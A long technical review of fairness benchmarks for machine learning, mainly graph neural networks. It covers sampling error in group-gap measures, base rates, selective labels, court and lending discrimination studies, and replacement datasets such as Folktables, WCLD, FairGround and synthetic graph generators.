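Method B seems to remove three quarters of the gap. Suppose the two methods disagree about six people in the smaller group and seven in the larger, and B accepts five of the six and four of the seven. The standard error of the 7.2-point improvement is then 5.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −3 to 17 points. Without the individual predictions, a reader would have to treat the two results as independent, which would raise the standard error to 8.2 points.

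Papers should also repeat the experiment on many random divisions of the data, use the same divisions for every method, and report the difference between methods on each one. Sasaki used five divisions, which is better than using five seeds on one division, but the results table gives variances, which are easy to misread. For example, it lists an ordinary GCN's ΔSP on Bail as 8.26 ± 0.05. Sasaki appears to have calculated the variances on fractions and multiplied them by 100, which would make the standard deviation about 2.2 points. FairGNN's result of 7.26 would then be well within the normal variation.

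Repeating the train/test split doesn't add people to the dataset. Even if every NBA player were used for testing in turn, the standard error of ΔEO would still be about 7 points. Reducing it to 1 point on data like German Credit would require about 11,000 test clients, more than ten times as many as the file contains. Papers should therefore state how many people in each group have the positive label, and should not rank methods when the difference between their gaps is too small to detect with the data.

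Signed gaps would help too, because they show which group a model favours and whether the direction changes between runs. Before seeing the test results, researchers should fix the stopping rule, the data preparation and the number of settings to try, and apply them to every method. They should compare gaps at similar accuracy and include a baseline model that gives everyone the same prediction.

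## Does a smaller gap mean less discrimination?

A smaller gap means less discrimination only if discrimination caused the gap, and the benchmark files do not contain enough information to tell whether it did. ΔSP and ΔEO measure gaps in predictions. A gap in recorded outcomes is a difference in base rates, such as the shares of men and women who repaid. Unequal treatment happens when a lender, judge or employer decides differently about people who are alike in every way that should matter. Each of these three can occur without the others. For example, repayment rates will differ if one group earns less, even when a bank treats all applicants alike, and they may be the same at a bank that unfairly turns women away.

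### What base rates do to the gap

Even a model that made no mistakes would have a ΔSP of 7.5 points on German Credit or Bail, because the groups' base rates differ by that much. (In Bail, they are 41.4% and 33.9%.)

A model that brings ΔSP to zero on German with as few mistakes as possible would have to accept 23 bad clients from the group of 310 labelled as women, which would lower accuracy by 2.3 points. Refusing good clients from the larger group instead would take 52 mistakes. On Bail, the smallest loss of accuracy that brings ΔSP to zero is about 3.7 points.

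Real models make many more mistakes than this, so ΔSP depends heavily on where the mistakes fall. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, the MLP reached a ΔSP of 0.8 points on Bail only because its mistakes lowered one group's rate of positive predictions relative to the other's. On German, its ΔSP was almost the same as a perfect predictor's, although it misclassified 29% of the clients.

Unequal base rates also set the fairness measures against each other. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that no classifier can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ, unless its predictions are unrelated to the true outcome. Suppose a model accepts a share t of the people with the positive label and a share f of the others, and these shares are the same in both groups. If the base rates are p₀ and p₁, then

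ΔSP = |t − f| × |p₀ − p₁|

Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank with 8,000 past mortgage applications. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 (33%) repaid on time, and of 2,000 young workers, 200 (10%) did. A model that preselects 30% of both good and bad risks in each group satisfies both criteria, but it is no better than a lottery. A more useful model that preselects 80% of good risks and 10% of bad risks in each group would preselect 33% of the experienced workers and 17% of the young ones. Many legal and professional frameworks rely on parity because it requires no labels, but Bargh and colleagues advise checking base rates before enforcing it.

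Graph papers mostly report ΔEO, which is weaker than equalized odds because it ignores people with the negative label. A model can therefore bring both ΔEO and ΔSP to zero by accepting people with the negative label at different rates in each group. For example, a model that accepts 90% of the good clients in each German Credit group and half of the bad "men" would have to accept 59% of the bad "women" to reach a ΔSP of zero.

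A court that treats everybody alike can also have large gaps. Suppose it releases every defendant with a 10% risk of offending before trial and detains every defendant with a 50% risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants | 80 | 50 |
| High-risk defendants | 20 | 50 |
| Released | 80% | 50% |
| Released among those who would not offend | 72 of 82 (88%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |

ΔSP is 30 points and ΔEO is about 24, although two defendants with the same risk always get the same decision. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Criminal Court Outcomes* (Bushway, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for a continuous range of risks and concludes that failing such a test reveals little about whether a court is biased. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) defends this kind of rule, which sets one acceptable level of risk for everyone, as consistent with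 widely accepted legal standards. It also warns that the risk estimates may rest on biased records.

### When does closing the gap correct an injustice?

Whether a smaller gap means less discrimination depends on what caused the gap. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) distinguishes records that misrepresent people from records that accurately reflect their unequal circumstances.

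Suppose bank clerks wrongly recorded 23 punctual clients from the group of 310 as late payers. The true base rates would then be almost equal, and a model that accepted those 23 people would correct an injustice, even though each acceptance would count as an error against the recorded labels. But accepting any 23 more clients from the group would also bring ΔSP to zero. A model that picked them at random from the 109 clients with a bad label would accept about five of the wronged clients and 18 who really did pay late, and it would still refuse 18 punctual clients.

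Now suppose that the records are right, but one group repaid less often because employers underpaid its members. People do not choose the circumstances they are born into, so on one view a decision should not penalise them for the effects. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* takes this argument seriously but does not accept it for every inequality, because people can be responsible for some of their choices. But it considers whole groups unlikely to differ justly in such choices. On this view, parity may be right even though it makes predictions less accurate. It still may not be the best remedy, because a borrower who cannot repay ends up in debt, and a cheaper loan might help more than an extra approval.

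A gap can also come from how researchers divided the data. The "gender" groups in German Credit mostly separate single men from married ones, so closing the gap between them adds errors without compensating women for anything.

Misleading records are a problem of construct validity. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a firm that screens applicants by predicting their future performance reviews. Suppose each of two groups has 50 good employees, and biased managers give good reviews to all 50 in one group but only 35 in the other. A model that predicts every review correctly has a ΔEO of zero when measured against the reviews, but 30 percentage points when measured against who is actually good at the job. The same doubt applies when a dataset uses arrests as a measure of crime or salary as a measure of a player's worth.

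A model's error rate can sometimes be measured correctly even when some labels are wrong. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the measured share of offenders whom a model misses is correct if every recorded offence is real and the model's predictions are the same for undetected offenders as for detected ones. For example, if a model flags 24 of 40 offenders (60%) and the police catch a random 20 of the 40, about 12 of those 20 (60%) will have been flagged. In practice, the second condition is unlikely to hold exactly, because the chance of arrest depends on things like neighbourhood and criminal history, which also influence the predictions.

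When Fawkes and colleagues allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people in the Adult census data, the true equalized odds gap could, in the worst case, be as large as the measure permits. ΔSP was the most robust measure they tested because it does not depend on outcomes. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a biased decision from an accurate prediction. On German Credit, the gap in false negative rates, which is the same as ΔEO, was among the most fragile measures.

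### The applicants who are missing from the file

Lending data has selective labels, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This can hide discrimination completely.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. Each group has 40 strong candidates, 90% of whom would repay, 40 average candidates (70%) and 20 weak ones (40%). The loan officer can tell them apart in an interview but does not record the impression. The bank lends to all strong and average men, but it discriminates against women in one of two ways:

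| | Loans granted | Loans repaid | Repayment rate in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Women, if the bank accepts only the strong candidates | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Women, if the bank turns away half of the strong and average candidates at random | 40 | 32 | 80% |

In both cases, the bank refuses 40 women it would have accepted if they had been men. A researcher who sees only the granted loans finds that women repay more often than men in one case and just as often in the other. Using a fairness method to close the 10-point gap would favour men, who already got loans more easily.

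Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, call the first pattern bias reversal. They prove that the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more a model trained on the selected cases favours that group. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows something that is not in the data, as the loan officer does here, and that the outcomes in the data are correct. The model must also have each person's group as an input or be able to infer it from other features.

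They illustrated this with records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police between 2008 and 2013. They deleted some searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the model. The more biased the simulated officers were, the fewer Black pedestrians the model placed in the riskier half. Biased officers search Black people on weaker suspicion, so fewer of those searches find anything.

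The result depends on the label. Here is what three labels would show if the bank accepted only strong women:

| Label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, among people who got a loan | 80% | 90% |
| Got a loan, among all applicants | 80% | 40% |
| Got a loan and repaid it, among all applicants | 64% | 36% |

A model trained on either of the last two labels reproduces the bank's bias. German Credit has the first kind of label. The NBA label is closer to the second, because employers set salaries, so a model that predicts them well will reproduce any underpayment.

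Lenders can also influence whether people repay. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a bank sets credit limits and interest rates as well as choosing its clients. If higher interest caused four of the 36 reliable women to default, their repayment rate would fall from 90% to 80%, and the gap would disappear again. With even harsher terms, women would look like worse risks than men. A biased bank can therefore leave a gap in either direction or none, so the 7.5-point gap in German Credit is not evidence for or against discrimination by the bank.

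These problems are common in fairness data. In the table by Fawkes and colleagues, all 12 datasets that involve a concrete decision have a problem with the label, the selection of people or the institution's influence on outcomes. Eight, including COMPAS, have all three. German Credit has the selection and influence problems.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of credit algorithms for applicants as a whole. Lenders try to correct for this with "reject inference", which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that most fair classification methods make no such adjustment. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that simple adjustments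 do not guarantee fairness over time, and proposes accounting for the model's confidence in its predictions of missing labels. These methods usually need the refused applicants' features, but German Credit has no refused applicants.

### What a study of discrimination needs

A study of discrimination needs a record of the decisions. *Race, Prediction, and Pretrial Detention* (McIntyre and Baradaran, 2013) uses the State Court Processing Statistics, which include both the decision to release or detain and any new arrest before trial. The article that Agarwal and colleagues cite as the source of Bail draws on the same collection.

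Courts detained 43% of Black defendants and 34% of white defendants. Within the same county, the gap was 11 percentage points. McIntyre and Baradaran found that the gap disappeared among defendants with similar estimated chances of being arrested for a violent felony if released. About one in 50 released defendants were arrested for such a felony. Bail amounts followed the same pattern.

Whether this means that judges treated defendants equally depends on the controls, the factors that researchers hold constant. Researchers who use too few may mistake a difference in risk for discrimination, and Bushway and colleagues note that judges often know relevant facts that no dataset records. But some controls can hide discrimination. Suppose prosecutors bring a serious charge against 60 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants who did the same things, and judges detain everyone with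 a serious charge and release everyone else. The gap in detention rates is 30 percentage points, but it disappears if researchers compare only people with the same charge. Bushway and colleagues describe a study of federal courts in which Black defendants served about 9% more prison time than similar white defendants, mainly because of the charges that prosecutors chose. Controlling for the final charges would have made the difference insignificant.

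Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*, therefore control only for the risks that can justify detention. In ten years of records from one federal court, they found that Hispanic defendants were less likely to be released than white defendants with similar risks. The gap was much smaller when they controlled for everything they could observe. They traced the gap largely to prosecutors' requests at the first hearing, which a dataset with only the final decision would not include.

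This criticism applies less to McIntyre and Baradaran, whose main control is an estimate of risk. A more serious worry is that the estimate relies on arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the estimated risk for Black defendants is too high, and controlling for it could hide unequal treatment. McIntyre and Baradaran also had no outcomes for detained defendants. They argue that such errors either do not matter or make judges look more biased than they are.

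Other researchers have avoided some of these problems by using the nearly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* used this approach to study defendants in Miami and Philadelphia on the borderline between release and detention. If judges apply the same standard to everyone, borderline defendants of each race should be equally likely to reoffend. But the rearrest rate was 19.8 percentage points higher for white defendants, which suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. Simple regressions on the same data suggested, if anything, a bias against white defendants.

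Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two thirds of the racial gap in New York City's release rates to unequal decisions about people with the same potential for misconduct. In a summary with the same title, they add that 87% of judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants.

Bushway and colleagues object to both designs. The New York study compares people who would behave the same way if released, and the earlier court example shows that an unbiased court can fail this test. The borderline test can also mislead, because the harm of detention varies. Jail does less harm to a defendant who is certain to go to prison, since the time counts towards the sentence, so an unbiased judge might detain that person at a lower risk than other defendants.

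The studies cover different courts and define equal treatment differently, so their results do not simply contradict each other. But the researchers could at least test their explanations against actual decisions. The benchmark files offer much less:

| Data | Decision about each person | People who got the unfavourable decision | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Court Processing Statistics | release or detention, and bail | included | new arrests of released defendants |
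| German Credit | none, since everyone got a loan | missing | repayment |
| Bail | none | missing, if the data is about bail at all | probably return to prison |
| COMPAS | a risk score, but not the judge's decision | partly missing | new charges |
| NBA | salary | players without a contract are missing | nothing after the contract |

Even a record of the judge's decision may not be enough. In Chicago's main felony bond court, defendants with bail of $5,000 had to pay $500 to leave jail. Bushway and colleagues estimate that 72.2% of non-Black men and 53.5% of comparable Black men left within ten days. The judges had set the same bail for both groups, and Black defendants probably left less often because they had less money.

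### Do the benchmarks only need to test algorithms?

A common defence of these datasets is that they test algorithms, not banks or courts. Qian and colleagues, for example, judge graph datasets by whether the edges help prediction and whether they carry bias that a method could remove. For testing algorithms, it does not matter why the base rates differ.

As with COMPAS, the defence works for technical comparisons, but not for the claim that a method makes decisions less discriminatory. In the lending example where women repay more often, a method that removed their 10-point advantage would get a better fairness score on the benchmark. A bank that used this method would be harder on women, whom it already held to a stricter standard. The score would measure the gap correctly but favour the wrong method for treating women better. To test whether a method removes discrimination, researchers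 need data in which they know who was treated unfairly. Rambachan and Roth had such data because they set the officers' bias themselves.

Many researchers want to make both claims. Qian and colleagues motivate their work partly with concerns about ranking job applicants and predicting criminal behaviour, as is usual in the field. These are good reasons to study fairness, but a result on German or Bail does not show that a method would help in either setting.

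American law makes it even harder to draw conclusions about institutions from results about algorithms. It distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision depends on a person's group, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule burdens one group without sufficient justification. Bushway and colleagues expect a disparate impact case about bail to compare defendants with the same estimated risk. ΔSP ignores risk, and ΔEO compares people with the same later outcome. Grossman and colleagues add that courts have accepted policies that rank people by risk and apply a single threshold, which usually produces gaps on both measures.

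The records also come from particular times and places, such as a German bank in the 1970s or one Florida county in 2013 and 2014. Rules have since changed, though not always in the same direction. New Jersey sharply reduced its use of cash bail in 2017, and its jail population fell without an increase in missed court dates or pretrial misconduct. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023, while Georgia and Texas have strengthened it. The same risk score could therefore lead to release in one state and unaffordable bail in another.

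## Which other datasets can be used, and are they better?

Researchers now have much better tabular datasets than German Credit and COMPAS, but no graph dataset is yet a good all-round replacement. A good dataset needs a known origin, a meaningful label, a reliable sensitive attribute and enough people in each group. A graph also needs edges that help a model predict the label. The newest census and court tables have more than a million rows, so sampling error is small, but their labels still limit the conclusions researchers can draw. Several newer graphs have informative edges, but researchers chose some of those edges by looking at the labels. In other graphs, the groups' base rates differ enormously.

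### Census data with millions of people

*Retiring Adult* (2021), by Ding, Hardt and colleagues, introduced Folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The five standard tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, has public health insurance, has moved house or has a long commute.

*A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) explains that the income task covers people aged 16 and over who worked at least an hour a week in the past year and earned at least $100. The 2018 data has about 1.66 million such people. If a fifth of them are in the test set and half of those are women, the standard error of ΔSP is below 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 5.5 on German Credit. Researchers can also train a model on one state or year and test it on another.

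The main weakness of these datasets is their labels. Ding and colleagues chose the $50,000 income threshold to match the older Adult dataset, and no employer or bank uses it to make decisions. A gap in predicted income therefore can't show that an employer treated anyone unfairly.

Folktables is the most widely adopted replacement. For example, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) uses all five Folktables tasks in a study of 11,000 models.

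### Court records from Wisconsin

Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) built *WCLD*, a large alternative to COMPAS, from the public records of Wisconsin's 72 county courts. They paid $12,500 for a year's access and downloaded about 11 million records. The dataset has 1,476,967 criminal cases from 2000 to 2018. It includes sentences, detention and coded identities for judges, so researchers can study some of the courts' decisions as well as what defendants did later.

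The label is whether the defendant committed another crime within two years of the judgment, according to Wisconsin's courts. Ash and colleagues left out dismissed cases, so the label seems to count convictions, not arrests. They also left out everyone whose case ended after 2018, because the court records stop in 2020. This avoids the problem caused by the missing cutoff in ProPublica's file.

Time in custody is still a problem. Ash and colleagues had no jail records, so they treated the outcome as missing for sentences longer than 180 days. The outcome is missing in 12.9% of cases with Black defendants and 6.7% of cases with white defendants. Someone with a 170-day sentence stays in the data but may have been free to reoffend for only 18 months. A separate label for violent crime is less reliable, because the language model GPT-4 sorted about 45,000 charge descriptions and sometimes classified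 the same description differently.

The agency that filed each case recorded the defendant's race. About 5% of defendants were recorded as white in some cases and as another race in others. Ash and colleagues used the other race but kept a column listing every race recorded for each defendant, so researchers can check whether this choice affects their results.

WCLD is large enough to study groups that are too small to analyze in COMPAS. The usual COMPAS sample has 11 Native Americans, while WCLD has 63,862 cases with Native American defendants. XGBoost wrongly flagged 33% of Native American defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 25% of Black, 22% of white and 20% of Hispanic defendants, so a study of only Black and white defendants would miss the largest gap.

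The gaps also change over time. In a poster about the dataset, Ash and colleagues report that the gap between Black and white defendants in the rate of wrongful flags fell from about 8 points for the earliest cases to less than 2 for the latest, while the AUC hardly changed.

Each row is a case, so the same person can appear many times, and the 1.5 million cases involve fewer than 1.5 million people. Researchers should put all of a defendant's cases in either the training set or the test set.

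### Is there a European dataset?

In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe* (2024), Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues looked for European datasets that were freely available, at most 25 years old and about an outcome that is clearly good or bad for the person. They searched a database of more than 200 fairness datasets and found 22 that were tabular and had such an outcome. Three of these were European. One was too old, and access to another, the Dutch census, requires approval. That left only Student Performance, which covers 649 students taking Portuguese at two schools in Portugal.

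The student dataset is a weak test of fairness methods. A model trained without any fairness method already had almost no ΔSP or ΔEO between girls and boys. ΔSP was larger between students aged 18 or over and younger students, but older students have often failed a year, and past failure is a reasonable basis for predicting exam results.

Legast and colleagues then applied one fairness method to three datasets. On Adult, it reduced all the group gaps. On COMPAS, moderate settings made the gaps larger, and only the strongest settings reduced them, with a sharp loss of accuracy. On Student Performance, it never improved on the ordinary model's ΔSP or ΔEO between the sexes. Testing on only one of these datasets would have given a misleading impression of the method.

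### Forty-four tables in one package

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, a Python package that makes it easier to test on many datasets. It downloads 44 tables, prepares them in a documented way and splits them into training and test data. The tables come from 22 families of datasets. Folktables, for example, accounts for ten of the tables, German Credit for four and COMPAS for three.

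Simson and colleagues combined the 44 tables with different sensitive attributes to get 136 test scenarios, and tried seven fairness methods on each. No method was consistently best. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit alone, three of the seven never came first on either fairness measure, but across all 44 tables every method came first at least once. How well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute was an important influence on every method's results.

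The package has smaller collections for researchers who can't run all 136 scenarios. The smallest contains two Folktables tasks, mortgage applications, police stops in New York and a heart disease dataset. Simson and colleagues chose scenarios on which the methods' results had the lowest correlations with each other. This selects for varied scenarios but may also select for noisy ones, because random results have low correlations with everything. The heart disease dataset, for example, covers only 303 patients, so with 30% of them in the test set, the standard error of ΔSP could easily exceed 10 points.

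The default settings also need checking. For the original German Credit file, the default sensitive attribute is foreign worker status. This avoids the faulty gender column, but one of the two groups has only 37 people.

The mortgage data is the most useful of these tables for research on lending. American lenders must report what they decided about each application, so the file, unlike German Credit, includes people who were refused. It does not show who would have repaid, and the public version lacks credit scores, so a gap in approval rates between groups justifies investigation but does not prove discrimination.

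### Graphs with real links

Pokec is the most established alternative to NBA. Its Pokec-n sample has 66,569 users, but Sasaki counts only 6,299 with both a known label and a known region. If a fifth of them are in the test set, the standard error of ΔSP is about 3 points. That is lower than on NBA or German Credit, but still large compared with the gaps researchers want to reduce, which are often only 5 to 8 points. The sensitive attribute, region, also has no obvious connection to unfair treatment.

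Qian and colleagues built two more graphs from Twitter. In Sport, the people are basketball and baseball players, and a model predicts which sport they play. In Occupation, they are psychologists and computer scientists, and a model predicts their field. In both, the features come from people's tweets, and the edges show who follows whom. The edges help, since accuracy on Sport rises from 66.9% with an MLP, which ignores them, to 95.2% with a GCN, and on Occupation from 78.6% to 81.7%.

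In Sport, race nearly determines the label. Of the 1,763 white players, 1,627 play baseball, compared with 118 of the 1,745 Black players. A perfect predictor would have a ΔSP of about 85 points, so the GCN's 81 points don't show that the model is unfair. A model with a ΔSP of zero could classify at most 57% of players correctly. ΔEO is a more sensible measure here, but the GCN's ΔEO is only 3.5 points, which leaves little for a fairness method to improve.

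Occupation has a milder version of the same problem. About 49% of the men and 16% of the women are computer scientists, so a perfect predictor would have a ΔSP of 33 points. But the GCN has a ΔEO of 16 points, which a better model could reduce without making more mistakes. Qian and colleagues do not explain how they determined users' gender, so researchers should find out before relying on it.

### Famous people and their families

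Sasaki's FairGraphBase takes people from three knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about the world. Edges represent relationships such as parent and child. In YAGO and DBpedia, the model predicts whether someone works in politics, government, education or academia rather than in arts and entertainment, and the groups compared are people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In Wikidata, it predicts who is a politician, and the groups compared are men and women.

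The table compares an ordinary GCN, chosen by accuracy, with two simple reference points calculated from Sasaki's counts:

| | YAGO | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the graph | 127,752 | 152,035 | 1,108,347 |
| People with a known label and group | 57,200 | 3,257 | 85,725 |
| Accuracy of always guessing the more common label | 51.9% | 61.1% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy of the GCN | 69.9% | 54.9% | 67.1% |
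| ΔSP of a perfect predictor | 2.1 | 12.5 | 55.7 |
| ΔSP of the GCN | 24.4 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Only YAGO passes these checks. The GCN learns to predict the label there, and the gap between groups in its predictions is far larger than the difference in base rates, so there is a disparity for a fairness method to reduce. YAGO also has enough people to measure the gap to within about 2 points. On DBpedia, the GCN does worse than a constant guess. On Wikidata, it barely beats one, which explains its small gap. The fairness method FairSIN has a ΔSP of 21.1 on Wikidata, ten times the GCN's, but it is also 6 points more accurate. It looks less fair mainly because it has learned to recognise politicians, most of whom are men.

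Sasaki concludes that accuracy and fairness conflict more in knowledge graphs than in older datasets. The base rates make this almost inevitable on Wikidata but not on YAGO, so the conflict on YAGO is more interesting.

It is less clear whether the family links help, because none of the networks that Sasaki tested was an MLP. The published edge statistics may also have the region and label columns swapped in places. They show that about half of Pokec's edges join users from the same region and 95% join users with the same label, but Jiang and colleagues found that 95% join users from the same region.

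### What happens when researchers edit the edges?

Qian and colleagues also tried to repair the graphs whose edges were computed. In German Credit, they removed 4,000 edges between "men" with good credit and "men" with bad credit, and added 2,500 edges between people with the same label and recorded gender. The GCN's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%, while the MLP's stayed at 71.4%.

Their edge counts show how this changed people's neighbourhoods:

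| Clients | Neighbours with the same label, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Men" with good credit | 71% | 88% |
| "Men" with bad credit | 33% | 64% |
| "Women" with good credit | 64% | 71% |
| "Women" with bad credit | 42% | 60% |

Before the edits, most neighbours of a "man" with bad credit had good credit. Afterwards, most had bad credit, so a model can infer a good deal about his label from his neighbourhood. The edits used everyone's labels, including those in the test set, which causes label leakage through the edges. A bank could not add edges this way for a new applicant, because it would first need to know whether the applicant was going to repay.

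The 82.1% is therefore not evidence that graphs help to predict credit risk. Researchers can still use the edited graph for a narrower test of whether a method can use informative edges without also picking up group membership. Results can differ between the two graphs. FairGNN's ΔSP is 1.8 points on the original German graph and 18.9 on the edited one, while NIFTY's is between 4 and 5 on both.

The edited Bail graph has the same problem. The GCN's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.2%, above the MLP's 88.1%. The share of edges between people of the same race also rose, from 52% to 66%, so the edits strengthened the group signal too. The new graph keeps the original features, including any column that leaked the label.

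Downloading these graphs is safer than rebuilding them from the paper's description, which doesn't match the published counts. The paper describes adding 4,000 edges of one type to Bail, but the counts imply about 9,000. It describes removing 30,000 edges from Credit, but the counts show 300,000.

### How a synthetic generator works

A fully synthetic graph avoids the pretence that the people are bank clients or defendants. Qian and colleagues' Syn-1 is a good example. It has 5,000 invented people, and the generator works in three steps:

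1. It assigns each person a group (0 or 1) and a label (0 or 1) at random, with a 25% chance of each combination.
2. It draws 48 features from normal distributions. The averages of some features depend on the label, and those of the others depend on the group.
3. It considers every pair of people and links them with a probability that depends on their groups and labels.

Two people who both have group 0 and label 0 have a 0.8% chance of a link. There are about 1,250 people of this type, so each has about 10 neighbours of the same type (0.008 × 1,250). The chance of a link to each of the other three types is 0.2%, which adds 2.5 neighbours from each. Here is the same calculation for all four types:

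| Type | Expected neighbours | With the same label | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, label 0 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 95% |
| Group 0, label 1 | 11.25 | 7.5 | about 82% |
| Group 1, label 0 | 11.25 | 7.5 | 79% |
| Group 1, label 1 | 15 | 10 | 92% |

The 82% is inferred from the GCN's ΔEO. The GCN does better on the types with more neighbours, because an average over more people is less noisy. It tends to recognise label 0 in group 0 and label 1 in group 1, so it gives group 1 more positive predictions. Its ΔSP is 11.0 points, compared with 1.8 for an MLP. The base rates are almost equal, so this gap comes from the edges rather than the labels.

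FairGNN does well on this test. Its ΔSP is 1.8 points and its accuracy is 85.1%, 2 points below the GCN's. NIFTY's ΔSP is 15.8 points, worse than the GCN's. German Credit did not allow such a clear comparison.

Some generators don't separate the edges from the labels. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues control bias with a single setting, b. A person's label is the community they belong to, and their sensitive attribute matches it with probability (1 + b)/2. With two communities of equal size, a perfect predictor's ΔSP is b, or 50 points at b = 0.5. *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses communities of 600 and 400 people and an attribute that matches the label 70% of the time. If the communities are the labels, a perfect predictor has a ΔSP of 39 points. In both designs, a method has to misclassify some people to get a lower, and therefore better, ΔSP than a perfect predictor.

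*Grad2Fair* (2026) avoids this by calculating the label from features unrelated to the group. One of its two synthetic graphs has biased features and fair edges, and the other is designed to test biased edges.

Synthetic data also allows a proper test of counterfactual fairness. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023) describes a generator in which two people are more likely to be linked if they belong to the same group. Researchers can change one person's group and rerun the generator so that the person's features and links change too, whereas NIFTY's test on German Credit leaves the links unchanged.

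*FairCAT-generated datasets for benchmarking fairness-aware GNNs* (2026) describes sets of graphs that each vary one property. One set splits the groups 50/50, 70/30 and 90/10, another varies the correlation between the sensitive attribute and another feature from 0.05 to 0.95, and a third grows from about 33,000 to 8.4 million people. Researchers can use these sets to find out when a method stops working. The collection also includes imitations of German Credit and Pokec-n, but a faithful imitation of German Credit would copy its faults, so the controlled sets are the better choice. The description doesn't give link probabilities, which researchers would need to explain their results.

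Synthetic tests contain only the kinds of bias that their designers thought of, so a method can pass them and still fail on real data.

### Choosing a dataset

The right choice depends on what a researcher wants to find out:

| Purpose | Best candidate | Main weakness | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare methods for tables precisely | Folktables | labels involve no decision | widespread |
| Study predictions of reoffending | WCLD | more outcomes missing for Black defendants | apparently limited |
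| See whether a method works in many settings | FairGround | repeated and very small datasets | published in October 2025 |
| Study lending decisions | US mortgage applications | no repayment or credit scores | included in FairGround |
| Test methods on real links | YAGO graph, with Occupation as a second test | unclear benefit of YAGO's links; unexplained gender data in Occupation | apparently limited |
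| Isolate the effect of edges | Syn-1 | bias designed by researchers | apparently limited |
| Vary group size or scale | FairCAT | little documentation | no published use found |

WCLD's absence from FairGround is weak evidence that few researchers use it, because Simson and colleagues started from a survey that ended before WCLD appeared. The evidence of slow change is stronger for graphs, because researchers still regularly use the older ones. *Grad2Fair*, from July 2026, tests its method on Bail, Credit and a social network whose sensitive attribute is region. Dong and colleagues added two new graphs to five common ones for their 2024 benchmark, and researchers built separate synthetic data for each of three of the 2026 papers on graph methods. Researchers are trying alternatives but have not agreed on one, so results on the new graphs are still hard to compare between papers.
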